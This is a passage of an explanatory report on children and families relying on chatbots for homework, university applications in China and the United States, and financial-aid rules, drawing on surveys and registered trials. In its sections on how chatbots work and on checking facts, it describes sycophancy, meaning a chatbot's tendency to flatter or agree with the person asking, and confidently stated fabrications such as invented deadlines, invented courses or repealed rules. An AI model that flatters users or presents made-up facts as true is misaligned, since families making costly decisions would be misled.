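# Chatbots in children's education: relying on AI for planning, homework and school decisions

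## What families ask chatbots to do, and the terms needed to judge the results

A general chatbot is a consumer AI system, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Qwen, that answers questions on any subject and was not built for teaching. Families now ask these systems most of the questions that come up during a child's schooling. A ten-year-old asks how volcanoes work, a fourteen-year-old photographs a page of algebra and asks for the solutions, and a parent asks for a revision timetable that leaves Saturdays free. Later, families ask about larger decisions, such as which subjects to drop and which university to apply to. These decisions are part of educational planning, which means deciding what, where and how a child will study. Several companies also offer a tutoring mode, a setting or separate product in which the chatbot gives hints and asks questions instead of giving finished answers.

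### Who uses chatbots, and for what

McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, report a survey that the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, ran from 25 September to 9 October 2025. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, the most common uses of chatbots were searching for information (57% had done this), getting help with schoolwork (54%) and having fun (47%).

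The survey covered 1,458 pairs of one teenager and one parent, who answered online. The polling firm Ipsos drew them from a standing panel that it recruits at random, mostly from postal addresses, and it gives internet access to members who have none. The margin of error is 3.3 percentage points, so the true share using chatbots for schoolwork probably lies between 51% and 57%. That margin accounts only for chance in who was sampled. Most people refuse to join panels, and the response rate is 1.2% when every refusal since the first recruitment letter is counted. Pew weights the answers to bring the sample into line with the population, which helps less with traits it cannot measure.

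"Have ever used" also includes light users. Only 10% of teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, while 21% did some of it that way, 23% a little and 45% none. Heavy use was more common in poorer homes, at 20% of teenagers in households earning under $30,000 a year against 7% in those earning $75,000 or more. Of all teenagers, 48% had used a chatbot to research a topic, 43% to solve a maths problem and 35% to edit something they had written.

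Surveys of teenagers' AI use are hard to compare because they ask different questions. Pew's figure for 2024 was 26%, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026), but that question covered only ChatGPT, so the figures don't show that use doubled in a year. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports a survey of 1,017 teenagers, conducted by the research organisation NORC in April and May 2026, in which 70% said they used AI for schoolwork. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for children, asked about AI tools of every kind, including writing assistants such as Grammarly, so the gap between 54% and 70% is partly due to wording. Of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 68% used a multi-purpose tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and 14% used an AI tutor.

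Estimates of chatbot use vary far more for children under 13, largely because some surveys ask parents and others ask children. Pew Research Center's *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids* draws on a survey of 3,054 parents of children aged 12 and under, and Pew's chart from the same survey, *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch*, breaks down their reports of chatbot use by age. The other two surveys in the table asked children aged 9 to 17 directly. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 of them, and Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) surveyed 1,211.

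| Survey | Who answered | Child's age | Share who had used a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, surveyed May 2025 | Parents | 5 to 7 | 3% |
| | | 8 to 10 | 7% |
| | | 11 to 12 | 15% |
| Common Sense Media, surveyed March 2026 | Children | 9 to 12 | 58% |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, published October 2026 | Children | 9 | 36% |
| | | 11 | 55% |
| | | 9 to 12 | Nearly half |

Ten months of growth cannot easily explain a jump from 15% to 58%. Parents are often unaware that their children use chatbots. In Pew's autumn survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did, and another 28% of parents did not know. Parents of younger children may be just as unaware. The two surveys of children also differ, probably because the later one asked about free time and so left out some children who use a chatbot only for homework. About half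 of American 9- to 12-year-olds had probably used a chatbot by 2026, although the most popular ones officially require users to be 13.

Evidence on children under nine is thin. THE Journal's *Research* (2025) describes a Common Sense Media poll of 1,578 parents in which close to a third said their young child had used AI for school-related learning. That seems too high for chatbots alone, given Pew's figure of 3% for ages 5 to 7. Parents may well have counted reading and maths apps that include some AI.

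European figures are similar. In Britain, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) puts AI use at 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds and 66% of those aged 16 and 17. LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026) summarises a survey of more than 25,000 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 European countries. About seven in ten used generative AI, though many of the younger ones used it little or not at all. Many children had started using AI without deciding to, because it appeared inside a search engine or messaging app they already had.

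The closest figure on university choice comes from Common Sense Media's March survey. Of the children who used AI, 49% had asked it for advice on decisions about their future or goals, as had 64% of the 16- and 17-year-olds among them. The question was broad enough to include summer jobs and football trials. When all the children surveyed were asked whom they would consult about their future, 75% chose a trusted adult and 5% a chatbot.

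### The work, the plan and the judging

In these uses, a family can hand over three things to a chatbot. The first is the work, such as writing an essay or solving equations. The second is the plan, or deciding what to study, when and where. The third is the judging, or deciding whether the work or the plan is any good.

A student can hand an AI the work of an assignment, the judging of that work, or both. Common Sense Media's survey of teenagers shows how common each is, although the shares overlap because respondents could choose several answers. Among those who used AI for schoolwork, 25% used an AI answer unchanged, handing over both the work and the judging. The 35% who corrected or improved an AI answer using what they knew handed over much of the work but kept at least some of the judging. The 43% who did the assignment themselves and asked the AI whether it was right, and the 40%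 who wrote their own answer and asked for feedback, kept the work and handed over the judging. In Revealing Reality's *Children's Media Lives* (2026), a small British interview study, children described a similar range, from asking for ideas to having whole homework tasks done.

Some uses fall into more than one category. The 45% who asked for ideas on how to start an assignment handed over part of the work, but that part also resembles planning, because it is where a student decides what to say. Choosing a university can combine planning and judging. A school-leaver who asks for a list of eight courses hands over the planning. If the same student then asks the chatbot whether the list is sensible, they hand over the judging too, before anyone in the family has looked at a course page.

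Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for passing mental work to a tool, such as a calculator, a notebook or a chatbot. Cognitive surrender is a narrower term for accepting an AI's answer without forming one's own judgement. Judging deserves separate attention because it is how a family would notice that something had gone wrong with the other tasks they gave a chatbot.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

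A chatbot uses a language model, a large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. A company trains the model on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting the numbers inside the function until its predictions come close to what the writers wrote next. The trained model contains patterns from that writing, not the documents themselves. The patterns are strong where many people wrote about the same thing, such as the causes of the First World War, and weak where few did, such as the entry score for one course at one college. Training also stops at some date, so the patterns don't reflect later changes, such as a new fee.

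Further training turns this predictor into something that answers questions. People, or other AI systems, score sample answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. Since people tend to like agreement, this scoring is one likely source of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the person asking.

When a parent types a question, the software puts together one long text. It begins with instructions from the company, which the parent normally does not see and which set the answer's tone, limits and form. A tutoring mode may be little more than a different set of instructions, so the same model can produce a finished essay or a series of hints. The conversation so far and any attached files come next. The software may also use retrieval, which means looking up documents or web pages and adding passages from them to the text.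 Some products search for nearly every factual question, and others only when the user asks or the question seems to call for it. The model then predicts the first piece of an answer, adds it to the text, predicts the next, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Many current models produce a long stretch of working before the part that the user reads.

Nothing in that loop separates true sentences from false ones. A chatbot produces a made-up deadline by the same process, and in the same confident style, as a real one. A false statement that a chatbot presents as fact is usually called a fabrication, or hallucination. Retrieval lowers the risk by giving the model a real page to work from, though the page may be out of date or about a different course. In the March survey, 42% of 9- to 17-year-olds believed that AI can tell true things from false ones, and 35% said it cannot, which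 Common Sense Media marked as correct. That answer is slightly too simple, since a chatbot with access to a web page can compare a claim with it, but it is much closer to the truth than the answer the 42% gave.

Answers also vary from one run to the next. Suppose a student asks which university is best for her, and at the word where the model names one, its probabilities are 45% for university A, 35% for B and 20% for C. The software usually draws at random in roughly those proportions, so over twenty new conversations A would come up about nine times, B seven and C four. Each time, the model would go on to give reasons for whichever name had come up, and the reasons would sound equally confident. Asking the same question in several new conversations is therefore an easy way to check how firm a recommendation is, but it doesn't show whether the recommendation is right, because a model can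 repeat an error every time.

All of this limits what a chatbot can take into account about a particular child. A teacher has watched the child give up on a problem or get excited by a dissection, while a chatbot has only the text somebody typed or uploaded and any notes the product kept from earlier conversations. If a father writes that his daughter is good at biology and wants to help people, the model predicts advice that would suit the kind of person people describe that way. She may have got her marks by memorising, and she may hate hospitals, but the model won't have that information unless he mentions it, and he may not know. The chatbot can ask him questions, but his answers will still be his view of her. Shared accounts add a small risk, since notes from a brother's conversations can affect the advice his sister gets.

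### How to read the studies

Surveys show who uses chatbots, but they are a poor guide to the effects of that use. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 56% of the children who found it hard to stay focused on school assignments used AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of the others. If weekly users had lower marks, the chatbot might have lowered them, or children who were already struggling might have turned to the chatbot. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

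A randomised trial can show whether a chatbot caused a change in students' results. Researchers assign students to groups by chance, for instance by giving half of them a chatbot for a term. This makes the groups alike on average in ability, motivation, family income and everything nobody measured, so a later difference larger than luck would produce can be attributed to the treatment. Keeping the groups apart is difficult in practice, because 70% of American teenagers already use AI for schoolwork. Many students in the group without the chatbot will use one at home, and the trial then compares more use with less.

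Researchers often cannot randomise because schools or families have already made their choice. They usually use difference-in-differences instead, which compares the change in results among those who adopt something with the change over the same period among those who do not. Suppose that average marks rise from 60 to 66 in schools that bring in a chatbot, and from 58 to 62 in schools that do not. Subtracting the second group's 4-point gain, perhaps due to an easier exam, from the adopters' 6-point gain gives an estimated chatbot effect of 2 points. This assumes that the adopting schools would otherwise have improved as much as the rest, which would not hold if one of them hired an excellent head of maths in the same year. Good studies show that the two groups' results followed similar trends in the years before adoption.

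Studies use different tests, so researchers compare their results in standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how widely scores are spread. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of students fall within one SD of the average. Researchers calculate the effect by dividing the difference in points by the SD. If a test has an SD of 15 and the chatbot group scores 63 against 60 for the others, the effect is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 SD. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about 58th from the bottom out of 100. On a test with an SD of 6, the same 3 points would be 0.5 SD and would move the student to about 69th. An effect can therefore look large merely because the researchers tested similar students, whose scores bunch together.

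The size of the trial matters as much. With 100 students in each group and an SD of 15, a measured gain of 3 points has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the true effect could easily be zero. With 1,000 in each group, the margin shrinks to about 1.3 points. The margins are wider if researchers assign whole classes instead of single students, because classmates share a teacher.

What the test measures can matter more than any of this. Suppose that students who write an essay with a chatbot score 75, while a group without one scores 60. If the test has a standard deviation of 15, the gap is one full standard deviation, a very large effect in education research. But the score reflects the combined work of the student and the chatbot, and it would be just as high if the student had pasted in the question and learned nothing. To find out what students can do themselves, both groups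 have to take an unaided test, meaning one without AI. It has to be supervised, because students can use AI on a take-home paper. A test some weeks later is better still, because it also shows what they have retained. A score earned with the chatbot is a fair measure of how good the finished work is when students can count on having the tool.

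## Choosing a university and a subject with a chatbot

Choosing a university is one of the highest-stakes decisions that families plan with a chatbot, and more families make it at once in China than anywhere else. The gaokao, China's national university entrance examination, drew 12.9 million registrations in 2026, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Candidates sit it in early June. Sixth Tone's *Gaokao Results Trigger Wave of College Admissions Scams* (2026) reports that most provinces published this year's scores between 23 and 26 June and that applications closed a few days later. In those few days, each applicant submits a list of universities and subjects in order of preference, which a computer system uses to match applicants to places. Essays and hobbies count for almost nothing, so much of the task is numerical.

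### From a score to a list

A student who has just received her exam score can learn little from it alone, because a harder paper lowers everyone's marks and 600 points may be worth more one year than the next. She therefore looks up her provincial rank, which is her position among the candidates in her province. Universities set aside places for each province, so she competes only with those candidates.

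She then compares her rank with past cutoffs. A university's cutoff is the rank of the last student it took from her province. A cutoff of 15,000th last year suggests she would get in comfortably, while a cutoff of 8,000th suggests she has no real chance. She sorts the universities into ambitious, realistic and safe choices and puts them in order. For each one, she lists the subjects she wants and, in many provinces, whether she would accept a different subject if those are full.

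A general chatbot without a database is poorly suited to the middle steps, since few people write about one college's cutoff in one province. Jiang Guanjun, who leads algorithm work on Alibaba's chatbot Qwen, has conceded that general models make factual errors here and lack an adviser's experience of balancing ambitious choices against safe ones. Alibaba launched a specialised tool inside Qwen on 10 June 2026 to address this. According to *千问高考志愿填报Agent上线，打破志愿填报信息差* (2026), an account of the launch on the Chinese business site 财经网, engineers trained a version of Qwen on the reasoning of experienced human advisers and connected it to 39 tools, including web search, employment data and a program that matches applicants to universities. The tool's database covers nearly 3,000 universities and more than 2,000 subjects.

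The student enters her details and preferences, even vague ones such as not wanting to live too far from home. She gets a report of 15 to 40 pages, and can change it by replying that she dislikes one university or wants more finance courses. The software also checks its own list and may warn her that the subjects on it are too scattered. Alibaba tested the model on simulated candidates covering about 400,000 combinations of circumstances. These tests don't show how often real students got into the universities on their lists, or whether they were happy there.

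Alibaba's rivals offered free services at the same time. *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (Zhang, 2026) lists those from Tencent (which makes the chatbot Yuanbao), Baidu and ByteDance (which makes Doubao). Human advisers review what Baidu's AI writes, according to *高考落幕，千问、百度们争当志愿填报“参谋”* (可杨, 2026), a report in a Chinese business daily. The Ministry of Education relaunched its own free service, Sunshine Gaokao, on 13 June. It holds real admissions data for 31 provincial-level regions and makes AI recommendations based on an applicant's rank and school subjects. Because a ministry runs it and sells nothing, it is a good place to check a company's recommendations.

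### How many families use these tools

Alibaba said on 24 June that more than 14 million people had used Qwen's application tool since the university entrance exam, according to 新浪财经's *阿里千问：今年已有超1400万人使用千问AI咨询高考志愿* (2026). By 8 July, the company counted over 40 million people who had asked Qwen about applications and related matters, and 23 million free reports, according to 新浪网's *AI填志愿成新趋势* (2026). Alibaba had given out nearly 13 million reports the year before.

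These are the company's own counts, and they don't translate into a share of candidates. Forty million users is three times the number who registered for the exam. Family members on separate phones count as separate users, and one family can order several reports. Alibaba's product manager also told 可杨 that many users of Quark, the company's earlier gaokao service, had been in lower years or even middle school. The market research firm iiMedia forecast 92 million users of AI application tools for 2026, about seven per candidate, and estimated that 78.4% of candidates had used AI to search for universities or draft a list. Even if that estimate is far off, using AI somewhere in the process has become normal.

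Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Turn College Admissions Into Latest AI Battleground* (2026) describes the free service as part of a competition for users among firms that had already spent heavily on marketing earlier in the year. iiMedia's chief executive told 可杨 that the firms also gain detailed user profiles and training data about education. This doesn't make the advice bad, but families should know that the firms use the service to recruit customers.

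### The case for free advice

Alibaba's product manager said that under 5% of candidates' families hire a professional adviser, according to IT之家's *阿里千问上线“中国首个全周期高考志愿填报Agent”，提供免费咨询服务* (2026). Alibaba has an interest in a low figure, but this one is believable because some individual consultations cost tens of thousands of yuan. For the other families, the alternative to a chatbot is a relative's opinion, a busy teacher and a thick guidebook.

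*How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (He, 2026) describes a ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou who consulted several chatbots because he could not afford a consultant. His son grew up in the northern province of Shanxi and hoped to study in Shenzhen, in the far south, but the family had known only about universities near home. The driver thought the chatbots were worse than a human consultant but very useful, and he valued them for showing him options across the country. This is the strongest point in the tools' favour, because finding universities that a family has never heard of depends more on broad knowledge of universities than on knowledge of the child.

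Human advice can also be poor. An investigation by the state broadcaster CCTV, which Sixth Tone summarised, found consultancies charging from 4,000 yuan (about $590) to over 10,000 yuan, depending on the adviser's supposed seniority. Many of the advisers were salespeople with less than two months in the job. One insider said they were told to claim ten years' experience and shown how to fake a certificate. In the livestreams that draw parents in, some consultants took their "expert" answers from free chatbots that parents could have used themselves, and one struggled on air to operate the AI search tool.

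A good adviser still knows things a chatbot doesn't. A final-year student in Tianjin told Xinhua that she would use AI to screen universities against her rank but would trust people over it if the two disagreed, because it doesn't understand her personality or her family's plans for work. Her teacher warned that the tools may miss the latest guidance or misread the rules, and an industry observer told Zhang that they sometimes invent courses.

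### What a percentage chance rests on

Application tools often turn the comparison of ranks into a percentage chance of admission. This percentage depends heavily on an assumption that the family may never see, even though it looks like a measurement.

Suppose our student ranks 12,000th and last year's cutoff at her favourite university was 11,000th. She gets in this year only if the cutoff moves out by at least 1,000 places, so her chance depends on how much cutoffs move from year to year. Assume that this year's cutoff follows a bell curve centred on last year's. If the SD of that curve is 1,500 places, she needs a shift of at least 1,000 ÷ 1,500 = 0.67 SD, which happens about 25% of the time. If the SD is 500 places, she needs a shift of at least 2 SD, which happens about 2% of the time.

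The assumption affects every choice on her list:

| Last year's cutoff | Chance if the SD is 1,500 places | Chance if the SD is 500 places |
|---|---|---|
| 11,000th (ambitious) | 25% | 2% |
| 12,500th (realistic) | 63% | 84% |
| 15,000th (safe) | 98% | Over 99.9% |

When cutoffs vary a lot from year to year, she has a better chance of getting into her ambitious choices and a worse chance of getting into her safe ones. A tool that assumes too little variation will make an ambitious choice look not worth listing when it is, and will make her too confident in the safe ones. With a 98% chance of admission, a student who relied on that one safe choice would still miss it about one time in 44. Adding a second safe university helps, but less than multiplying the two small risks would suggest, because a change in the number of candidates can move many cutoffs together.

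The SD is hard to estimate because there are so few years of data. Suppose that four years of cutoffs at her favourite university give an estimated SD of 900 places, and so a chance of 13%. The 95% range for the SD runs from roughly 510 to 3,360 places, which puts her chance anywhere between about 2.5% and 38%. A model can do better by pooling data from similar universities and accounting for how many places each one offers this year, since a course with ten places in a province will usually have a cutoff that varies more from year to year than one with three hundred. But a figure like "27%" is more precise than the data can support.

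A family can test the figure without statistics by asking for the cutoff ranks for the past four or five years, checking them against the official figures, and seeing how often this student would have got in. If the answer is one year in five, the university is an ambitious choice, whatever the exact percentage.

### Why an ambitious first choice is safe

China's provinces use parallel admission, in which a computer processes candidates strictly in order of rank. When it reaches the student in 12,000th place, it goes down her list and sends her file to the first university that still has room. Nobody ranked below her can have taken a place yet, so an ambitious first choice uses up only one line on her list.

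Under the older system, universities filled their places from first-choice applicants before considering anybody else, so a student rejected by her first choice could find the other universities on her list already full. Habits from that time may be one reason many students are still too cautious. Chen, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *The Effect of Simulated College Admissions with AI Advice*, note that many end up with what Chinese families call "high score, low placement", at a less selective university than their rank would have earned. Students can avoid this by listing universities in true order of preference. A student who puts a safe university above one she would rather attend will get the safe one, because the computer places her at the first university on her list with room.

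The opposite mistake is to list too few safe choices. If a student's rank is too low for every university on her list, she drops to a lower tier. Dishonest consultants exaggerate this danger to frighten parents into signing contracts.

Refusing reassignment also carries a risk, which is easier to overlook. In many provinces admission has two stages. The computer first sends the student's file to a university, which then assigns her a subject, again by rank. Higher-ranked students may have filled all five or six subjects she named there. If she ticked the box accepting reassignment, the university can put her in another subject with room, perhaps one she would never have picked. If she refused, the university sends her file back. By then the computer has finished with her list for that round, so her remaining choices, including the safe ones, no longer count. She has to wait for a supplementary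 round, where universities offer leftover places, or for a lower tier.

An ambitious first choice is therefore safe only in the first stage. A student who just clears a university's cutoff is near the bottom of its intake, so the popular subjects are already full when her turn comes. If she refuses reassignment to another subject, she risks being rejected and losing the other choices on her list as well. She can remove most of that risk by accepting reassignment or by leaving out universities where she would not want the subjects she is likely to be given. Some provinces, including Shandong, avoid the problem by making each line of the list a single subject at a single university.

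A chatbot can help here because these are logical rules rather than matters of taste. A family could give it the province's current rulebook and the finished list, and ask it to find any line that the computer could never reach, or any university where refusing reassignment might leave the student with nothing. The family should then check the chatbot's findings against the rulebook.

### When many students get the same advice

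A university's admission cutoff depends on other applicants' choices, and a tool that millions of people use can change those choices. Education experts quoted in CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026) warned that heavy reliance on AI could lead to a surge in similar applications. Such a surge could make the predicted cutoffs wrong.

A hypothetical university has 100 places for one province. Last year it filled them evenly from students ranked between 9,000th and 13,000th, one for every 40 ranks. This year a popular tool recommends it as a realistic choice to students ranked from 11,000th to 12,500th, and 60 of them who would otherwise have gone elsewhere put it near the top of their lists. Fifty places go to students ranked above 11,000th, as before. The usual applicants and the newcomers below that rank fill the other fifty by about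 11,770th. Our student in 12,000th place would have had a margin of 1,000 ranks last year, but this year she is rejected because of the tool's recommendation.

Another university has lost those 60 applicants and become easier to enter. Next year both cutoffs will mislead applicants in the opposite direction, because the crowded university will look too hard to enter and the other will look easy. Chinese families already know a version of this pattern as "big and small years". AI tools could make it worse if they all use the same tables in the same way. There were 23 million Qwen reports for 12.9 million candidates, which is certainly enough to have this effect, but the experts' warning is a prediction and is not based on a measured change in cutoffs.

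A company could reduce the problem by tracking how many users it has pointed towards each university and adjusting its estimates, but a general chatbot has no such count. A student can best protect herself by ordering her list well and spreading her choices, since a surge in applications to one university does her little harm if she has real alternatives below it.

### American families

American applicants don't work from a single list or a single score. Each college sets its own requirements, deadlines and prices, and the search can take more than a year, so a chatbot mostly helps with finding and comparing colleges. The best data come from EAB, a consultancy that has a commercial interest in finding that AI matters, because it sells enrolment services to colleges, including help with becoming more visible in AI answers.

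EAB's *How Students View and Use AI in College Search* (2026) reports a survey of 5,095 high-school students in October and November 2025. It found that 46% had used AI tools to gather information about colleges, up from 26% in the spring. The sample was 72% female and 63% in the final year of school, so it represents girls close to applying better than American teenagers in general. Among those who had used AI in their search, 62% had used it to look for colleges that would suit them, 48% to research application requirements and 27% to prepare applications, for instance by writing essays.

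AI also changed which colleges some students considered. In the same survey, 34% said that AI research had increased their interest in a college, and 18% had removed a college from their list because of AI results. EAB doesn't make clear whether the 18% is a share of all the students or only of those who used AI in their search. If it is only of those who used AI, about 8% of all the students had dropped a college this way. Dropping a college because a chatbot said it doesn't teach marine biology can be a good decision if the chatbot was right, but a bad one if it made that up. The survey doesn't show how many students dropped a college because of wrong information, though students did report AI answers that clashed with colleges' own websites.

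Fewer students trust AI tools than use them. Only 7% named AI tools among their two most trusted sources, and 7% among the first sources they turn to when looking into a particular college.

EAB asked students whether advances in AI technology had changed the subjects they were considering. The press article *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges. Is That a Good Thing?* (Prothero, 2026) instead reports that a quarter of students had given up on a subject because of what their AI research turned up. A student who abandons graphic design because she fears that AI will take the jobs may never have asked a chatbot about it.

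Reports of EAB's 2026 survey of parents disagree on how many use AI to research colleges. *AI Gains Ground as a College-Search Tool for Parents* (Walsh, 2026) puts the share at about one third, while The EDU Ledger's *More Than Half of Parents Now Use AI to Research Colleges* (2026) puts it at 57%. EAB's own announcement, *More than Half of Parents Use AI to Research Colleges* (2026), supports the higher figure, reporting that 57% of the 2,515 parents had used tools such as ChatGPT to evaluate colleges and compare options. It also reports that 34% had discovered new colleges through AI, which may be the source of the lower figure. Only 11% of parents listed AI among the most helpful sources, compared with 53% for colleges' in-person events and 37% for college websites.

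### What human advisers achieve

Whether a chatbot is good enough depends on what advice a student would otherwise get, and American schools often provide very little. EAB's head of enrolment consulting told Prothero that even good school counsellors have hundreds of students each. The American School Counselor Association recommends no more than 250 students per counsellor, but the national average in recent years has been around 375. If a counsellor with 375 students spent a quarter of a 1,500-hour working year on university advice, each student would get one hour. Counsellors also deal with timetables, bullying and family crises, so many students probably get less.

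Intensive human help can have large effects. In *Why Do College-Going Interventions Work?* (2017), Scott Carrell and Bruce Sacerdote ran randomised trials with final-year pupils in New Hampshire who were at risk of not applying to college. University students met regularly with the pupils to work through their applications. The offer of a mentor raised college enrolment among young women by about 15 percentage points, but had much smaller effects for young men. Neither information alone nor money alone had a detectable effect.

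Kelli Bird, Benjamin Castleman and colleagues found something similar on a far larger scale in *Nudging at Scale* (2021). They sent reminders and information about applying for student aid to more than 800,000 American students, but the messages made no difference to how many enrolled in college.

The trials suggest that a chatbot that mainly provides better information will do little for students who were not already going to apply. It might do more if it keeps a student working through the forms week after week, as the mentors did. But the mentors would notice if a student stopped turning up, while a chatbot usually does nothing until the student opens it. Information may be more useful to students in China, where nearly everyone who gets a good enough score already intends to apply and the problem is choosing well.

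### Trials now under way

Researchers have registered at least five randomised trials of AI guidance on what to study after school. Besides the Chinese trial by Chen and colleagues, they include *Can AI Guidance Improve University Programme Decisions?* (Kohler, 2026) in Denmark, *AI and Study Choice* (Hertweck et al., 2026) in Germany, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of an AI-Based Guidance Tool for Post-Secondary Planning* (De Witte and Polanco-Jimenez, 2025) in Belgium, and *AI Recommendations for Centralized University Applications* (Monachou, 2026) in Greece. Registering a trial means publishing its design in advance, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing result.

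| Trial | Planned students | What the groups receive | Main outcomes | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Chen and colleagues | 900 | Information; information and a practice game; the game with AI advice | Selectivity of the university that admits them; ambition of first choice | August 2026 |
| Denmark, Kohler | About 2,000 | A chatbot, or the national information website | Changed choices, knowledge, confidence and stress | December 2026 |
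| Germany, Hertweck et al. | 15,000 | A chatbot that only answers questions; one that also describes fields; one that also suggests courses | Sense of fit, changed choices, certainty | November 2027 |
| Belgium, De Witte and Polanco-Jimenez | 800, from migrant backgrounds | Chatbots with four different personalities | Intention to enter higher education | November 2026 |
| Greece, Monachou | About 1,100 | Recommendations from an online platform, or a control group | Whether students would list the suggested courses; trust and confidence | May 2026 |

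Three of the five planned to finish before December 2026, but none of the registry entries contains results.

The Chinese trial comes closest to the decisions described above. Its participants, from two schools in Shaanxi and one in Shandong, had received their scores but had not yet submitted their university lists. They played six rounds of a game. In each round, they received an imaginary rank, listed up to three universities, competed against 17 simulated applicants and saw the result. One group also saw a language model's recommendation in each round. The researchers will take the students' real admission outcomes from official records, so the data won't depend on what students report.

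In a 2025 pilot with 109 students, those who played the game got into universities about 0.2 SD more selective than those who were given only information. Because the sample was small, the margin of error is nearly 0.4 SD either way, so the true effect could be zero. The pilot did not test AI advice.

The full trial may not isolate the AI's contribution. Its main test is for a steady rise from the first group to the third. If the game helped and the AI recommendations added nothing, both groups that played would still do better than the first, and the trend would still look positive. Only a direct comparison of the two game groups can show whether the recommendations helped, and with 300 students in each, it can reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 SD or more. The recommendations were also about the game and the same for everyone in the group, so the trial won't show whether a personal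 report from Qwen leads to a better list. Students in all three groups could also have used Qwen at home.

The German and Belgian trials give every group a chatbot, so they can show which style of chatbot works better, but not whether having one is better than having none. The Belgian outcome is also weak because it measures what students say they intend straight after the conversation, and an enthusiastic chatbot might raise intentions that fade by the time the forms are due. The Greek trial relies mostly on what students report about their own choices and trust.

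The Danish trial has the cleanest comparison, because its chatbot draws on the same public information as the national website that the other group uses. Any difference should therefore come from the conversation rather than from better data. The trial also tests how realistic applicants are by comparing each one's estimate of her chances with the actual entry grade. Kohler expects only 5% of those invited to take part, and volunteers are probably keener than other applicants, which limits how far the results will apply. The plan is to link participants to government records of where they applied and whether they later dropped out. Dropout is the outcome closest to what families want to know, but the records won't be informative until participants have had at least a year of university.

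## Checking the facts: costs, deadlines and entry rules

A family with a list of universities next needs to know what each one costs, when applications close and whether the student meets the entry rules. Unlike the choice of university, these questions have right answers, which an official body has usually published. A general chatbot can still get them wrong, and a student who relies on a wrong answer can lose a grant, a place or a visa.

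### Why these questions are hard

Colleges frequently update their requirements and deadlines without any central notice, according to *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026), which presents a prototype assistant for filling in application forms. As a result, a model's training data holds several versions of a rule, and people have had more time to write about the old ones.

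American financial aid shows how quickly these facts can change. Students apply through the FAFSA (Free Application for Federal Student Aid), and the government publishes a new eligibility guide for each academic year. Officials revised the 2026–27 guide in August 2025 because a new law had changed the formula (Seeklander, *Updates to the 2026-27 Student Aid Index*). They published the 2027–28 guide in June 2026 (Federal Student Aid, *Availability of the 2027–28 Student Aid Index*, 2026), so a student starting college in autumn 2027 needs a different document from a friend who started in 2026. The form itself became shorter in October 2026 (Smith, *Shorter FAFSA arrives as new federal borrowing limits raise college affordability concerns*, 2026).

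One question can also involve several sets of rules. A student who asks what she needs to study abroad is asking about visa law, the college's entry requirements, language tests and proof of funds. If the answer gets three of these right but leaves out the fourth, she may still be turned away.

Finally, people leave out facts that matter. Encoura, an American enrolment-services company, collected questions that students had typed into ChatGPT, including "How much will I get from FAFSA?" The FAFSA is only a form, and the amount depends on the family's finances and the college's price, neither of which the question mentions. An aid officer would ask about both, and a chatbot can too, but models tend to answer without the missing facts. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 22,066 questions and answers that another model had generated from British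 government web pages. The models rarely declined to answer, they wrote at length, and their accuracy varied widely.

A chatbot that explains a topic well may still get the figures wrong. Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez of the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, asked models about public education data. The models explained concepts well, but their answers were much worse when the question called for a specific figure, such as enrolment at one school or graduates' earnings from one course.

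### The $54,000 question

The Pell Grant is the main federal grant for American students from lower-income families. In February 2025, a former financial aid officer asked ChatGPT whether a student whose parents earned $54,000 would get one. ChatGPT explained eligibility using the Expected Family Contribution, which the government had already replaced with the Student Aid Index (New America, *FAFSA and Student Loan Help Is No Place for AI*, 2025).

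This was one question to one unnamed version of ChatGPT, in an article opposing a plan to replace call-centre staff with AI. It shows that a model can still present a repealed rule as current, but not how often that happens. The article's comparison of chatbots with a coin flip is even weaker evidence, because it is based on a BBC test of news summaries.

The correct answer takes some work. For the academic year 2026–27, Federal Student Aid, the government office that runs the scheme, sets three routes to a grant:

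- A student gets the maximum if her parents don't have to file a tax return, or if their income is at most 175% of the poverty guideline (225% for a single parent). The guideline is an official income figure that depends on family size and state.
- Otherwise, the grant is the maximum minus her SAI, as long as the result is at least the minimum grant.
- If that formula gives too little, she still gets the minimum if her parents' income is at most 275% of the guideline (325% for a single parent).

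The maximum is $7,395 and the minimum $740, according to *SAI reference tables (2026-27)* (2026), an unofficial website that reproduces the government's figures. A new rule for 2026–27 excludes students whose SAI is $14,790 or more, twice the maximum grant. The income tests use the 2024 poverty guideline, which was $25,820 for a family of three in most states and $31,200 for a family of four. At $54,000, a full-time student could expect the following:

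| Family | Income limit for the maximum | Income limit for the minimum | Grant at $54,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parent, one child | $45,990 | $66,430 | At least $740 |
| One parent, two children | $58,095 | $83,915 | $7,395 |
| Two parents, one child | $45,185 | $71,005 | At least $740 |
| Two parents, two children | $54,600 | $85,800 | $7,395 |

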